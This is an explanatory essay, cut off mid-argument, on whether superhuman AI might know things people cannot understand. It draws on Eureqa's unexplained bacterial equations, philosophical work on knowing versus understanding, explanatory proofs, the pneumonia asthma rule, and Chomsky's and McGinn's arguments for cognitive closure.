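# The cognitive horizon: what superhuman AI may know that people cannot understand, and how to live with it

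## What is the cognitive horizon?

The cognitive horizon is the supposed boundary between what people can come to understand and what only a more capable mind can. It has become a practical concern because machines now produce results that people can check and use but cannot explain. The worry predates today's AI systems, and one of the best early cases involves a bacterium and a fairly simple program.

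Gürol Süel, a biologist then at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center, had a large set of measurements showing genes switching on and off and nutrients rising and falling inside single bacterial cells, but he did not know what rules connected them. According to *Limits of Science* (2010), an episode of the American radio programme Radiolab, he sent the data to Hod Lipson, a roboticist at Cornell University, and Lipson's doctoral student Michael Schmidt. They had written Eureqa, a program that searches data for equations. Almost at once, it returned two equations that fitted the data and predicted what the cell would do next, but nobody could say why they worked. Süel recalled that the team would think they had understood the equations and then decide that maybe they hadn't. Lipson said they could not publish an equation they couldn't explain.

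People understand how Eureqa itself works. The user gives it a table of measurements and a few building blocks, such as addition and multiplication. Eureqa combines these at random into equations, nearly all of them useless, and tests them against a sample of the data. It keeps the ones that do slightly better, swaps pieces between them and tests again, billions of times, as Schmidt explained in Slate's *Robot Invasion* (2011). It also picks the data points that the current equations fit worst, so the test gets harder as the equations improve. From film of a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another, which swings chaotically), Eureqa took about a day to arrive at textbook laws of motion, without being given any physics. In at least one false start, Lipson and Schmidt asked for something in the pendulum's motion that never changes, and the program returned the number 42, by Lipson's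 account in Science News' *Software Scientist*.

Only part of what happened to Süel's equations is on record. In about 2011, Lipson said in Cornell Alumni Magazine's *Rise of the Machines* that the group had struggled for three years to work out what the equations meant, and that he might just have found the answer. The Science News article, apparently from early 2012, adds that Süel had come up with a possible equation of his own, and that Eureqa's was simpler but scientists were still trying to interpret it. No published explanation seems to have followed.

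Roger Guimerà and Marta Sales-Pardo later used Eureqa in their own research and found that a slight change to the data could produce a completely different formula. They built a successor on firmer statistical ground, but it also sometimes gave several equally good equations. According to Quanta Magazine's *Powerful ‘Machine Scientists’ Distill the Laws of Physics From Raw Data*, they traced the problem to the data: above a certain level of noise, no method can recover the equation that generated the numbers, because many equations fit about equally well. Measurements on single cells are noisy, so Süel's equations may have been two of many that would have fit, with no deep reason for their particular form. Their successful predictions are evidence that Eureqa hadn't fitted pure noise, but they don't rule out other formulas that predict about as well.

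The same two researchers had a happier case in 2017, when their program returned a short equation for when a cell divides. The equation multiplies the cell's size by how hard its neighbours are squeezing it, and it predicted division ten times more accurately than size alone. The biologists could make sense of it because the product has the units of energy. Guimerà still doubted that any reviewer would accept "we fed it to an algorithm" as a method, so the team tested hundreds of pairs of variables by hand, got the same answer, and reported that analysis.

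### Strogatz and the end of insight

The Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz gave the worry its best-known name in "The End of Insight", a short essay in Edge's *What Is Your Dangerous Idea?* (2006), a collection about ideas that are dangerous because they might be true. He wrote that mathematical proofs were growing more complex and relying on enormous computer calculations. Mathematicians could still find out what was true, but they were "less and less able to understand why", a line Horgan quotes in a later column with the same title. If this could happen in mathematics, Strogatz expected it to happen in physics next, and then in biology and the social sciences. People would end up accepting results on the authority of science, much as they once accepted them on the authority of religion.

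On the radio four years later, he said there had been a window in which people could know things and also know why they were true, and he feared that "it may only be a moment". He told Slate that the window opened with Newton, about 350 years ago. He thought it was closing because a brain or an economy has billions of interacting parts, while human memory gets hazy somewhere past a thousand.

Strogatz had not always minded the prospect of losing understanding. Three years before the essay, he wondered in *Who Cares About Fireflies?* whether understanding was overrated. The goal, he reasoned, was to control diseases and avoid ecological disasters, and doing so without understanding might be good enough. In 2018, after the program AlphaZero had beaten the best chess software, he imagined machines that would explain their reasoning and bring a new era of insight. He predicted that this era would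 then end as the machines advanced beyond human understanding.

Süel, whose equations had prompted the radio discussion, was less gloomy and expected that simple principles would eventually be found for even the most complicated processes. Horgan, a science journalist, replies that science has always been more about power than understanding, and that physicists have long built devices on a quantum theory that makes no sense to them. His reply has some force in the empirical sciences, where the facts usually come before the explanation, sometimes long before, so an unexplained equation about a bacterium is fairly normal. Strogatz's case is stronger in mathematics, where a theorem used to come with a proof that people could read. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with a remark by the mathematician Bill Thurston that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding",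 not theorems by themselves, which implies that a theorem with an unreadable proof is unfinished work.

### The fact and the reason for the fact

The distinction behind all this is very old. In the *Posterior Analytics* (book I, chapter 13) Aristotle separates knowledge of a fact from knowledge of the reason for the fact. His example is the planets, which do not twinkle as the stars do. Someone might argue like this:

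- What does not twinkle is near.
- The planets do not twinkle.
- Therefore the planets are near.

The argument is valid, and Aristotle accepts the premises. But it does not give the reason for its conclusion, because the planets are not near *because* they fail to twinkle. It is the other way round, and the argument can run the other way round too:

- What is near does not twinkle.
- The planets are near.
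- Therefore the planets do not twinkle.

Now the argument goes from cause to effect, and whoever follows it learns why the planets don't twinkle. Modern astronomy more or less agrees with this explanation. A planet is close enough to show a small disc, and the flicker from different parts of the disc averages out. But both arguments are equally valid, so a person could have a flawless proof that the planets are near and no idea why they are.

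In modern usage, *knowing that* something is true means having a justified true belief in it, whether or not one grasps why it is true. Philosophers have found counterexamples to this definition, but they matter little here. *Understanding why* something is true means grasping the reasons well enough to explain it, apply it to new cases and say what would change it. This ability comes in degrees. Süel's team had some of it, because they could predict new measurements. But they could not explain the equations, and presumably could not have said how the equations would change if someone deleted one of the cell's genes.

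Radiolab's hosts described insight as the "Oh, I get it!" feeling of seeing the reasoning, and Lipson said much the same to Slate. That feeling is a poor test of understanding, since Süel's team had it and then lost it when they looked harder.

Aristotle also noticed that one person can know a fact while another knows the reason for it. He writes that the doctor knows that round wounds heal more slowly, and the geometer knows why. Nearly everyone is in the doctor's position about nearly everything, which is not alarming as long as someone else knows the reason. The cognitive horizon concerns truths whose reasons no human knows, and perhaps no human could know.

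### What people mean by the phrase

The term "cognitive horizon" has no agreed source, and writers use it loosely. *The Cognitive Horizon* (Glitchford, Wraith and Prtvoč, 2026), a pseudonymous web essay, applies it to a difference in kind between human beings and a superintelligence. *Beyond the Cognitive Horizon* (Martinez, 2026), which is self-published, applies it to the point at which a system has too many variables and feedback loops for an observer to keep in mind at once. Neither work is authoritative. Unlike a difference in kind, which would be fixed, Martinez's horizon depends on the observer and moves with training and tools, so a mathematician sees relationships on a page where a novice sees symbols.

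Journalists have a rival term, "post-comprehensible AI". The Axios article of that title (VandeHei, 2026) describes advances in fields so specialised that almost nobody can follow them. But a result that ten thousand specialists understand is still within the cognitive horizon, even though everybody else must take their word for it.

AI safety researchers call a system strongly "cognitively uncontainable" when it can win by means that people did not imagine, could not invent and would not understand even after a glimpse of them. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) takes the term from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. According to the institute, a machine can be unpredictable in this way while being less capable than a person overall, if it searches a region of possibilities that people handle badly. Eureqa, which nobody would call a superior mind, fits that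 description well, since it left four or five clever people puzzled by two equations. The "more capable mind" in the definition of the horizon therefore need only be more capable at the task in question.

All these phrases also blur the difference between what a machine knows and how it works. Eureqa's workings can be explained in a paragraph, but its result baffled a laboratory. The reverse is true of a neural network that tells dogs from cats. Any child can see that its answer is right, but the network consists of millions of numbers that do not show which features it has learned to recognise. Philosophers call a process epistemically opaque when its user does not or cannot follow the relevant steps, and much of the writing on incomprehensible AI is about this opacity in how the machine works, rather than about what it knows. *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (Pettersen, 2026) reports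 one example, an editorial in *Science* in which Eric Horvitz and Robert West argued that the opportunity to keep AI intelligible is shrinking.

VandeHei's article describes both a proof that no human yet fully understands and the AI model that helped to find it. The proof is of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, calls the model an "alien mind that we don't understand". A complete account of how the model works might not make the proof any easier to follow, and a clear textbook on the proof would not explain the model. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, addresses the problem of understanding the knowledge by proposing a new field, "machine hermeneutics", to interpret and explain science done by machines. The two problems are connected when the only evidence for a claim is that a machine made it, because people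 then need to know something about the machine before they have grounds to believe the claim.

### Four ways a reason can be missing

People can know that something is true without understanding why, and this can happen in several quite different situations. *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010), which is about limits in physics, distinguishes between what the laws of nature forbid, what people have not reached yet, and what may exceed human ingenuity. When people lack the reason something is true, it helps to distinguish four situations.

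**People don't understand some things because nobody has worked them out yet.** Johannes Kepler spent four years on another astronomer's observations before he settled on an ellipse for the path of Mars, which he published in 1609. He could not adequately explain why the path was an ellipse. Newton did so in 1687, with mathematics that did not exist in Kepler's day. For most of a century, the explanation could have been mistaken for something beyond human understanding. Problems of this kind need more work, and sometimes a long wait.

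**The reason is too long or intricate to hold in mind.** The Riemann proof runs to 17 million lines of code. A computer can check every line, but there are too many for a person to take in. One remedy is digestion, which means shortening, explaining and reorganising a correct result until people understand it. People can also divide the reason among themselves, though then no single person has all of it.

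**The reason needs concepts that people cannot form.** Lipson hoped to make Eureqa explain its findings in terms its users already knew, the way one tells a child that an airplane has wings like a bird and an engine like a car. He thought this would fail for some laws, and that explaining them to people would be like "trying to explain Shakespeare to a dog". Philosophers use the term cognitive closure for cases where a mind's ways of forming concepts can never reach a particular concept or theory. Human examples are harder to give because people can't describe a concept they can't form, though the philosopher Colin McGinn has proposed the link between brain and consciousness. A concept isn't out of reach just because it has no name. In later work, Lipson's team had a program determine how many variables it takes to predict the flicker of a campfire, and nobody had names for the variables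 it used. Lipson compared them to "the flaminess of the flame", and people might well learn to think in such terms. If people really can't form a concept, however, explanation won't help, and they will have to do without it unless evolution or design changes the human mind.

Arguments that people can never understand what advanced machines know often rest on limits of time or size. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares people to a finite-state automaton, a very simple kind of computing machine, which cannot recognise some patterns that a machine with more memory can. But it concedes that people with infinite time would be in the same class as a superintelligence, which makes the barrier one of time and memory. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) describes an "Intelligence Horizon" that is also a limit of size. It says people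 understand a move only if it breaks up into steps that are each simple enough for a human mind, meaning that the complexity *K* of every step is no greater than a human limit *B*. If no such chain of steps exists, people can check that the move succeeded but can never follow how. That conditional claim may be right, but the main evidence offered for it is a single Go move, the 37th in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took the move for a mistake and later recognised it as decisive, which seems more like evidence of a reason nobody had worked out yet than of one people cannot understand.

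**There is no reason.** Some facts have no explanation shorter than the facts themselves. Strogatz's essay, quoted in tychoish's *dangerous ideas*, gives the example of cellular automata, simple programs whose behaviour can be so inscrutable that the only way to learn what they will do is to run them and watch. "Observation replaces insight," he wrote. Coincidences are another example. Martinez imagines that he happens to be wearing a red shirt every time he lights his gas stove. The correlation is nearly perfect, but there is nothing in it to understand. In such cases, searching further for an explanation is wasted effort, and people can only check the fact and decide how far to rely on it.

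The right response depends on which situation researchers are in, and that can be very hard for them to tell. Süel thought his equations were an ordinary unsolved problem, which would justify a few more years of thought. If Strogatz was right about the number of interacting parts, the team needed a good simplification or had to settle for prediction. If the problem was noise, they needed cleaner data, because those particular equations had no explanation.

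## What is lost when we know that something is true but not why?

Süel's team could predict what their bacterium would do next, which for many purposes is all anyone wants from an equation. What they lacked was an understanding of why, and philosophers disagree about what that consists of. Some think it is a skill, which a person could lack even with all the relevant facts. Others think it is just more knowledge, so anyone who lacks it only needs to learn more facts.

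### Hills's six abilities

Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, worked out a detailed version of the skill view in *Understanding Why* (2016). Suppose that q is the reason why p is true. On her account, someone who understands why p believes both of these things, and in the right circumstances can also:

- follow somebody else's explanation of why p
- explain why p in their own words
- conclude that p from the information that q
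- draw the matching conclusion in a similar case, from a slightly different reason to a slightly different result
- give q as the reason when told that p
- give the right reason in the similar case, when told the result

Hills calls this set of abilities "cognitive control". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) repeats her example of a person who believes that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy. Someone could believe this because a trusted friend said it, and have only a vague sense of how the reason supports the conclusion. They could repeat the explanation but might not know whether the same reason applies to a cousin who is a bit short of money this month.

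The two abilities that involve similar cases are the hardest to fake, because a student can memorise an explanation, and even a paraphrase of it, but not the answer to a question nobody has asked yet. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen and guess how changing one part will affect the rest.

### The child and the faulty wiring

Duncan Pritchard, another philosopher, gives the example of a house that burns down because of faulty wiring. The father knows this and understands it. When his young son asks why the house burned down, the father tells him, but the boy has no idea how wiring could start a fire. Pritchard concludes that the boy now knows why the house burned down but does not understand why.

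Hills's list gives the same result. The boy can correctly answer someone who asks what caused the fire, but if he sees a frayed cable behind the neighbours' fridge, he will not conclude that their house is in danger.

Paulina Sliwa (2014), in *Understanding and Knowing*, denies that there is any gap between knowing why and understanding why. Better understanding, in her view, is simply more knowledge. She considers what the father and son could each have suspected before they learned the cause of the fire. The father could have suspected insurance fraud, a forgotten candle, an electric heater or a careless smoker. The son could perhaps distinguish a fire that somebody lit from one that just happened. So when they learn that the wiring caused the fire, they learn different things. The father can now rule out the candle and the fraud, but may still wonder whether the problem was a fuse or worn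 insulation. The son can rule out that somebody lit the fire on purpose, but not that the vacuum cleaner exploded.

Sliwa says that if the boy has no idea what faulty wiring is, he doesn't know why the house burned down. He knows only that something the grown-ups call "faulty wiring" caused the fire. This seems right, and many adults likewise know only the name of the illness they have.

Ordinary speech only partly supports her view. "Jane understands why the drug works but doesn't know why it works" sounds like a contradiction, as it should if understanding requires knowledge. But "John knows why the house burned down but doesn't understand why" sounds fine, which counts against her. She replies that in such sentences "knows why" may mean only that John knows that some sentence about the fire is true.

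The main question is whether someone could have all the facts and still lack the ability. Suppose the father supplies the missing facts: worn insulation lets a current jump, the jump makes sparks, and sparks can set dust alight. Most children would then understand, which favours Sliwa. But a child could also recite all of this and still not see that the neighbours' cable is dangerous. The father could add that if all those things are true, then this cable is dangerous too, and the child could accept that and still not draw the conclusion. At some point a person has to make the inference, and accepting more premises is no substitute. Lewis Carroll made a joke of this in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), in which the Tortoise grants every premise that Achilles writes down and keeps declining to conclude anything.

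This supports Hills, though perhaps only slightly. Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa, whose replies the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, say that ordinary knowledge already requires abilities of this kind. For example, someone who knows that a traffic light is red must also be able to notice when it changes. If knowing a fact includes being able to use it, the two views are fairly close. The dispute continues. Michele Palmira's *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding* argues against Sliwa that knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and Morita's *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause* (2024) still counts the question among the most debated in the field.

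The two sides also disagree about whether luck can prevent knowledge. Pritchard imagines someone who asks a fire officer why a house burned down but could easily have asked an impostor. He thinks this person understands why it burned down but, because of that luck, doesn't know why. Sliwa answers with a detective who notices the decisive clue only because a large spider walks over it. Hardly anyone would deny that the detective knows who did it, so luck in finding good evidence doesn't seem to prevent knowledge.

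Sliwa's detective seems the better argument, but Pritchard's example shows that people who understand a reason can often check it without going back to the source, while people who know only the conclusion usually cannot. If the fire officer turns out to be a fraud, the father can inspect the cables himself. The boy has only his father's word, and if he can no longer trust that, he has nothing else to rely on.

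### One theorem, two proofs

In mathematics, it is possible to have conclusive evidence for a statement and still not see why it is true. A standard example is the formula for the sum of the first n whole numbers:

1 + 2 + 3 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

One proof uses mathematical induction, which works like a row of dominoes. The formula is right for n = 1, because the sum is 1 and 1 × 2/2 is also 1. Now suppose it is right for some number k, so that the first k numbers add up to k(k + 1)/2. Adding the next number gives

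k(k + 1)/2 + (k + 1) = (k + 1)(k + 2)/2

and this is the formula for k + 1. So if the formula holds for any number, it holds for the next one. Since it holds for 1, it holds for 2, therefore for 3, and so on for ever.

The other proof pairs the numbers off. Write the sum twice, the second time backwards:

1 + 2 + 3 + … + n

n + (n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1

Every column adds up to n + 1, because each step to the right adds one on the top line and takes one off the bottom line. There are n columns, so the two lines together come to n(n + 1), and one line is half of that.

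Both proofs establish the formula, but someone who has read only the first might still wonder where the "divided by 2" comes from. In the second proof, we divide by 2 because we wrote every number twice.

Mark Steiner (1999), in *Sum of the first n positive integers*, suggests that a proof explains if one can replace its subject with a related one and get a new theorem from the same idea. The pairing proof passes this test. For example, the numbers in 3 + 7 + 11 + 15 + 19 go up in fours. If the sum is written forwards, and then backwards underneath, each of the five columns adds up to 22, so the sum is half of 110, or 55. The induction doesn't help one find the new sum, because one usually has to know the formula before starting. According to William D'Alessandro, in *Explanation in Mathematics*, philosophers have widely criticised Steiner's general theory and mostly consider it unpromising.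 His observation about these two proofs does not depend on that theory.

Not everyone agrees that the induction fails to explain. Philip Kitcher and James Robert Brown both hold that such proofs do explain, and Brown's reason is that passing from each number to the next is what best characterises the whole numbers. Marc Lange (2009), in *Why proofs by mathematical induction are generally not explanatory*, tries to settle the matter with a single assumption, that explanations cannot run in a circle. An induction doesn't have to start at 1. It could start at 5, where the sum is 15, then climb as before and also go down, because

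k(k + 1)/2 − k = (k − 1)k/2

which is the formula for k − 1. This proof is just as valid. If the first proof explains the theorem, then the formula's being true for 1 helps to explain why it is true for 5. If the second proof explains it, then its being true for 5 helps to explain why it is true for 1. They can't both be right, and Lange sees nothing to choose between them except where they start. He concludes that neither explains anything.

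Baker, in *Mathematical induction and explanation*, replies that the second proof is longer and has an extra downward step, and asks whether such differences could make it a worse explanation. Another of D'Alessandro's examples seems to be a bigger problem for Lange. Adding up the odd numbers from 1 always gives a square: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and so on. Arranging dots shows why. Three dots in an L shape around a single dot make a two-by-two square. Five more around that make a three-by-three square, and each new L needs exactly two more dots than the last. Most people find that this explains the result, yet the argument goes from each square to the next, just as an induction does.

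Lange could answer that the first dot explains nothing, since one could also start with a five-by-five square and peel off the L shapes. That is probably true, but it suggests that the explanation is in the step. The step in the dot proof shows how an odd number fits around a square, whereas the step in the induction for n(n + 1)/2 is algebra that happens to give the right result.

The pairing proof also relies on induction. Course notes from SUNY Geneseo point out that its "and so forth" assumes that the pattern continues, and that mathematicians use induction to make such an assumption rigorous. So a fully careful version may contain both the pairing and an induction, with the insight coming from some lines and the certainty from others. A reader who wants to know why the result is true will skip the lines that matter most for checking it.

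Some theorems have been proved, but no known proof explains why they are true. One is the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Its proof relies on a computer to check well over a thousand separate cases. D'Alessandro compares this to being told that metals conduct electricity because gold does, and silver does, and copper does. He quotes the mathematician Paul Seymour, who would still like to know the "real" reason. Mathematicians will work hard for such reasons even when they don't doubt the result. Calculations had already shown that a certain infinite sum cancels to zero, but in 2015 an online collaboration set out to explain why, and David Speyer eventually wrote the paper that explained it.

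### New cases, and the edge of a rule

Someone who knows the formula n(n + 1)/2 without knowing why it works can add up the first million numbers in seconds, but won't know how to add up numbers that go up in fours. When we don't know why a result holds, the most obvious loss is that we can't extend it. In mathematics this may also be the largest loss, because a proved theorem has no hidden exceptions.

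But even a theorem covers only the cases that meet its conditions. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares on the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle add up to the square on the longest side. Most proofs give the reader no idea what happens if the angle is 91 degrees. Steiner describes one that does better. A line from the right angle that meets the longest side at 90 degrees cuts the triangle into two smaller ones, each with the same shape as the whole. The areas of the two add up to the area of the whole. Each of the three triangles has a different side of the original as its longest side, and the areas of triangles with the same shape are proportional to the squares of their longest sides, so the squares add up too.

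If we widen the right angle a little, we can still cut off two triangles with the same shape as the whole, but they leave a sliver uncovered. The area of the sliver gives the correction to the theorem, and the corrected version is the law of cosines, which holds for every triangle. A person who knows this proof knows why the right angle matters and can work out how wrong the theorem is without it.

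Rules that people or machines learn from data have a bigger problem, because they come without a list of the conditions under which they hold. They have held so far where people collected the data, but perhaps nobody knows which features of those places they depend on.

### The asthma rule

The best-known example comes from a project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Rich Caruana, then a graduate student, trained a neural network that predicted deaths more accurately than the other methods. A colleague had trained a different program on the same patients, one that produced readable rules. One of these rules was that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

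Any doctor would find this absurd, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals knew of the danger and often sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

Suppose that 10 in 100 pneumonia patients without asthma die, and that asthmatics would die at a rate of 20 in 100 with ordinary care but get intensive care, which lowers the rate to 5. The records contain only the lower rate, so an accurate program will learn that asthmatics are half as likely to die as other patients. If a hospital then uses the program to decide whom to send home, it will send the asthmatics home without the intensive care that kept their death rate low, and the program's prediction will no longer hold for them.

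The usual test would not have caught the mistake either. Researchers normally check such a program on patients whose records they left out of training. Those patients came from the same hospitals and received the same care, so the asthma rule would have predicted their deaths very well.

The team decided against using the neural network on patients. It had presumably learned the asthma rule too, and they could have corrected for that, but they could not find out what else it had learned. They chose a simpler, less accurate method that they could read.

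Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues showed in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the sacrifice in accuracy had become mostly unnecessary. They went back to the pneumonia data, which covered about 14,000 patients, with a model that adds up a separate contribution from each fact about the patient:

risk score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + … + a few terms for pairs of facts

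Each f is a curve that a doctor can look at. The model predicted deaths about as well as the opaque methods in the comparison, and the asthma rule was visible in it. A history of chest pain also seemed to protect patients, presumably for the same reason. Because the contributions are separate, doctors can delete or redraw a curve they don't trust.

A readable model still doesn't explain anything by itself. It showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk, and the doctors supplied the reason from what they already knew about asthma and their own hospitals. This fits Sliwa's account rather well, since their extra knowledge made the rule look wrong. It also means that readability helps most where people already understand a good deal. If the rule had concerned some obscure protein in the blood, a doctor could have read it just as easily and suspected nothing. Deleting the asthma curve only partly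 repairs the model, which then treats asthmatics as average patients when they are in more danger. We can't tell from the records how much more, because few asthmatics in them went without the extra care.

### Answering for a decision

Suppose the hospital had used the model, and an asthmatic patient had asked why she was being sent home. "The computer gives you a low risk" would be true but of little use to her. If the doctor could say "because asthmatics usually do well", she could reply that they do well when they are treated in intensive care. People need to know the reasons for a decision in order to object to it as well as to accept it. American law therefore requires lenders to be able to give specific reasons when they refuse somebody a loan.

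The person who decides needs reasons too. Many philosophers find it odd to take someone else's word on a moral question, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat, even when that person is reliable. Hills argues that this is because in moral matters people want to understand, not just to be right. On this view, a judge who hands down the correct sentence without knowing why it is correct has done only part of the job. That seems plausible for judges but less so for doctors, since a very sick patient would probably care more about getting the right treatment than about discussing it.

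### Intellectual debt

When people use answers they can't explain, they build up what Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, calls "intellectual debt": the explanations that somebody still has to find. His *New Yorker* essay *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking* (2019) bases the term on "technical debt", which programmers take on when they write something quick that will need fixing later. Medicine has long built up intellectual debt by using drugs before anyone knew how they worked. Zittrain worries that machine learning makes it easy to do this in every field at once.

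He accepts that a single loan may do no harm. The danger comes from many loans together, because systems that nobody fully understands start to use one another's outputs. His example is a book on fly genetics whose price on Amazon rose to more than 23 million dollars in 2011. Two sellers were setting their prices automatically. One set its price slightly below the other's, and the other set its price about 27% above the first's, so each round of updates raised both prices by about a quarter.

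The example illustrates the danger of interaction well, but intellectual debt less well. Each seller's rule was simple, but neither seller knew about the other's. Even a complete understanding of your own system doesn't protect you from its interactions with a system you don't know about. The example fits intellectual debt less well because, once somebody looked at the prices, explaining them took only a little arithmetic. With two opaque systems, it might have taken a very long time.

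Zittrain also fears that money and talent will move from finding explanations to making predictions. That shift would be hard to reverse, because the theorists who could later find the missing explanations would no longer be there. His fear is a prediction about how institutions will behave, and he has little evidence for it beyond the obvious incentives.

### London's reply

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks critics of opaque systems are wrong to ask for explanations, at least in medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he argues that doctors already make many decisions they can't fully explain, and that this is often right. Medical knowledge of causes is patchy and frequently mistaken. Where it is, he says, explaining a result can matter less than being able to produce it reliably and having tested that ability. He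 takes this point from Aristotle, who noticed that people with experience often succeed where people with only a theory fail.

The history of heart drugs supports him. After a heart attack, patients with many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, and in the 1980s doctors commonly gave them drugs that suppress such beats. The reasoning was easy to follow, and almost everybody believed it. Then the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo and reported in 1989 that patients on the drugs had died at more than twice the rate of those on the placebo. The doctors could have passed most of Hills's tests, but not the requirement that the explanation be true. Because a bad explanation can feel just like a good one, a patient is safer with a treatment that has passed a trial than with one supported only by a plausible explanation.

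London's argument depends heavily on what counts as a test. The pneumonia network had passed a test of how accurately it predicted deaths among patients who received the usual care, but the hospitals wanted to use it to decide who would receive that care, and nobody had tested it for that purpose. London recommends limiting such systems to the specific tasks on which they have been shown to be accurate, so a hospital that followed his advice strictly would not have used the network to send patients home.

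The advice is sound, but it can be hard to follow. A trial shows that something worked for certain patients in certain hospitals. When the hospitals change their treatments or the patients get older, somebody has to decide whether the result still applies. If nobody knows why the treatment worked, there is no good way to tell which changes matter, so doctors must either repeat the trial often or risk relying on a result that no longer holds. Testing the pneumonia network properly would have meant sending patients home on its advice and counting how many died. The doctors who read the asthma rule found the same fault without putting any patients at risk.

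## Are there things no human being could ever understand?

The doctors who read the asthma rule could explain it because they already had every concept the explanation needed. Some philosophers think people will never have the concepts needed to understand certain truths. In their view, these truths have explanations that a different kind of mind might find easy, but no amount of teaching would enable a human being to understand them. The philosopher Owen Flanagan, who disagrees with them, named them the "new mysterians", after the 1960s rock band Question Mark and the Mysterians.

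### The rat and the prime numbers

In *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*, the linguist Noam Chomsky gives the example of a rat in a maze with numbered junctions, where the way through is to turn right at every prime number and left everywhere else. Rats can learn quite complicated mazes, so the rat might memorise the first ten turns, but it would have no idea that it should turn right at junction 11. Chomsky says the rat doesn't have the concept of a prime number and there is no way to give it one. Every other animal has limits like this, and he asks why people should be exempt.

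Since the 1970s Chomsky has used the word "problems" for questions within human abilities and "mysteries" for questions beyond them. In a lecture on what people can understand, Chomsky (2014) calls it a truism that there are mysteries. He argues roughly like this:

- The human mind is a biological system, just as the digestive system is.
- Whatever structure allows a biological system to do some things also prevents it from doing others.
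- Therefore some ideas, probably including some true theories, are out of the human mind's reach.

Chomsky thinks people will only ever consider a narrow range of scientific hypotheses. He thinks the mind's structure limits it much as the build that lets people run also keeps them from flying, and as an embryo that can grow into a human can't grow into an insect. He is glad of these limits, because a mind without them would have no direction and would get nowhere. But a hypothesis outside the human range might be obvious to a mind with a different structure.

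The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the premises, though they are hard to deny. A pocket calculator and a laptop both have a definite structure, but the calculator can do only arithmetic, while the laptop can run any program that fits in its memory. The laptop's limits don't rule out any particular kind of program. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, suggest that other animals may resemble an adding machine and people a universal computer. If that is even possible, a mind can be a biological organ and still be able to reach any true theory.

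Chomsky gives a better argument for a permanent limit than the truism does. He thinks the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce was plainly wrong to believe that evolution tuned human guesses to the truth because ancestors who guessed well survived. It is hard to see how an ability to do quantum theory would have helped those ancestors survive. But if nothing tuned the range of hypotheses humans can form to the whole of nature, it would be a strange coincidence for that range to cover all of it. This makes a permanent limit fairly likely, though it doesn't show where the limit is.

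Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, reached a similar conclusion without relying on evolution. Fodor (1983) uses the term "epistemic boundedness" for built-in limits on the problems people can solve, and therefore on what they can know. He thought any mind with a definite structure must have such limits. That would include an artificial mind. Besides missing concepts, *Epistemic boundedness* (1993) describes limits on how a mind can combine its concepts, on which hypotheses it arrives at, and on its overall capacity.

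If people would never think of a certain hypothesis, a machine could tell them. Supplying a missing concept would be harder. People do borrow concepts from experts. The philosopher Hilary Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet when he said "elm" he meant elms, because other people could tell the difference. But someone who borrows a concept may be able to repeat it and hardly reason with it, like the small boy with his idea of "faulty wiring".

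*Human intelligence* (Boudry, 2019) reports Daniel Dennett's reply, in a public debate, to the comparison between human and animal understanding. A dog will never find out whether there is a largest prime number, but it can't understand the question either. People can understand many questions that they can't yet answer, and by discussing them they arrive at better questions. Boudry wonders whether it is even coherent to suppose that people could understand a question perfectly well and never be able to answer it.

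The idea that some truths are beyond all human understanding seems coherent. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel considers people with a permanent mental age of nine. They can ask why a magnet pulls a nail across a table, but they will never understand Maxwell's equations, which are a large part of the answer. If everyone were like this, the equations would still be true, but nobody could understand them. Nagel thinks there is probably something that the rest of us are likewise unable to understand.

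Nagel's example is better than the rat because the people in it have language and curiosity, which Dennett thinks make all the difference. It shows that people could have a limit of this kind and never notice, but to show that we do have one, Nagel needs something like Chomsky's point about coincidence. Dennett's reply also leaves out any questions that people can't even ask. Chomsky expects there are some. Boudry accepts that there may be, but thinks it is arrogant to declare in advance that they will always stay unknown.

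### McGinn's closed minds

Colin McGinn went further than the others and argued that humans cannot understand one particular thing, how the brain produces consciousness. His 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* gave the standard definition of cognitive closure, in which a property or theory is closed to a type of mind that can never grasp it, though another type may be able to. Electrons, for example, are real even though monkeys presumably cannot grasp what they are.

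He illustrates this with a mind that can form an idea only by copying something it has perceived, which is how David Hume thought human minds work. Such a mind might watch water boil and wonder why, but it could never form the idea of a molecule. It would be permanently puzzled by something quite ordinary, and might well conclude that boiling was a miracle. McGinn thinks people are in this position with consciousness. His argument has four steps:

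- Some natural property of the brain, P, explains how the brain produces consciousness.
- People can look for P either by introspection or by studying the brain.
- Introspection shows what an experience is like, but nothing about how it depends on the brain.
- Studying the brain reveals tissue and signals, and the theories that explain tissue and signals only introduce more things of the same sort.

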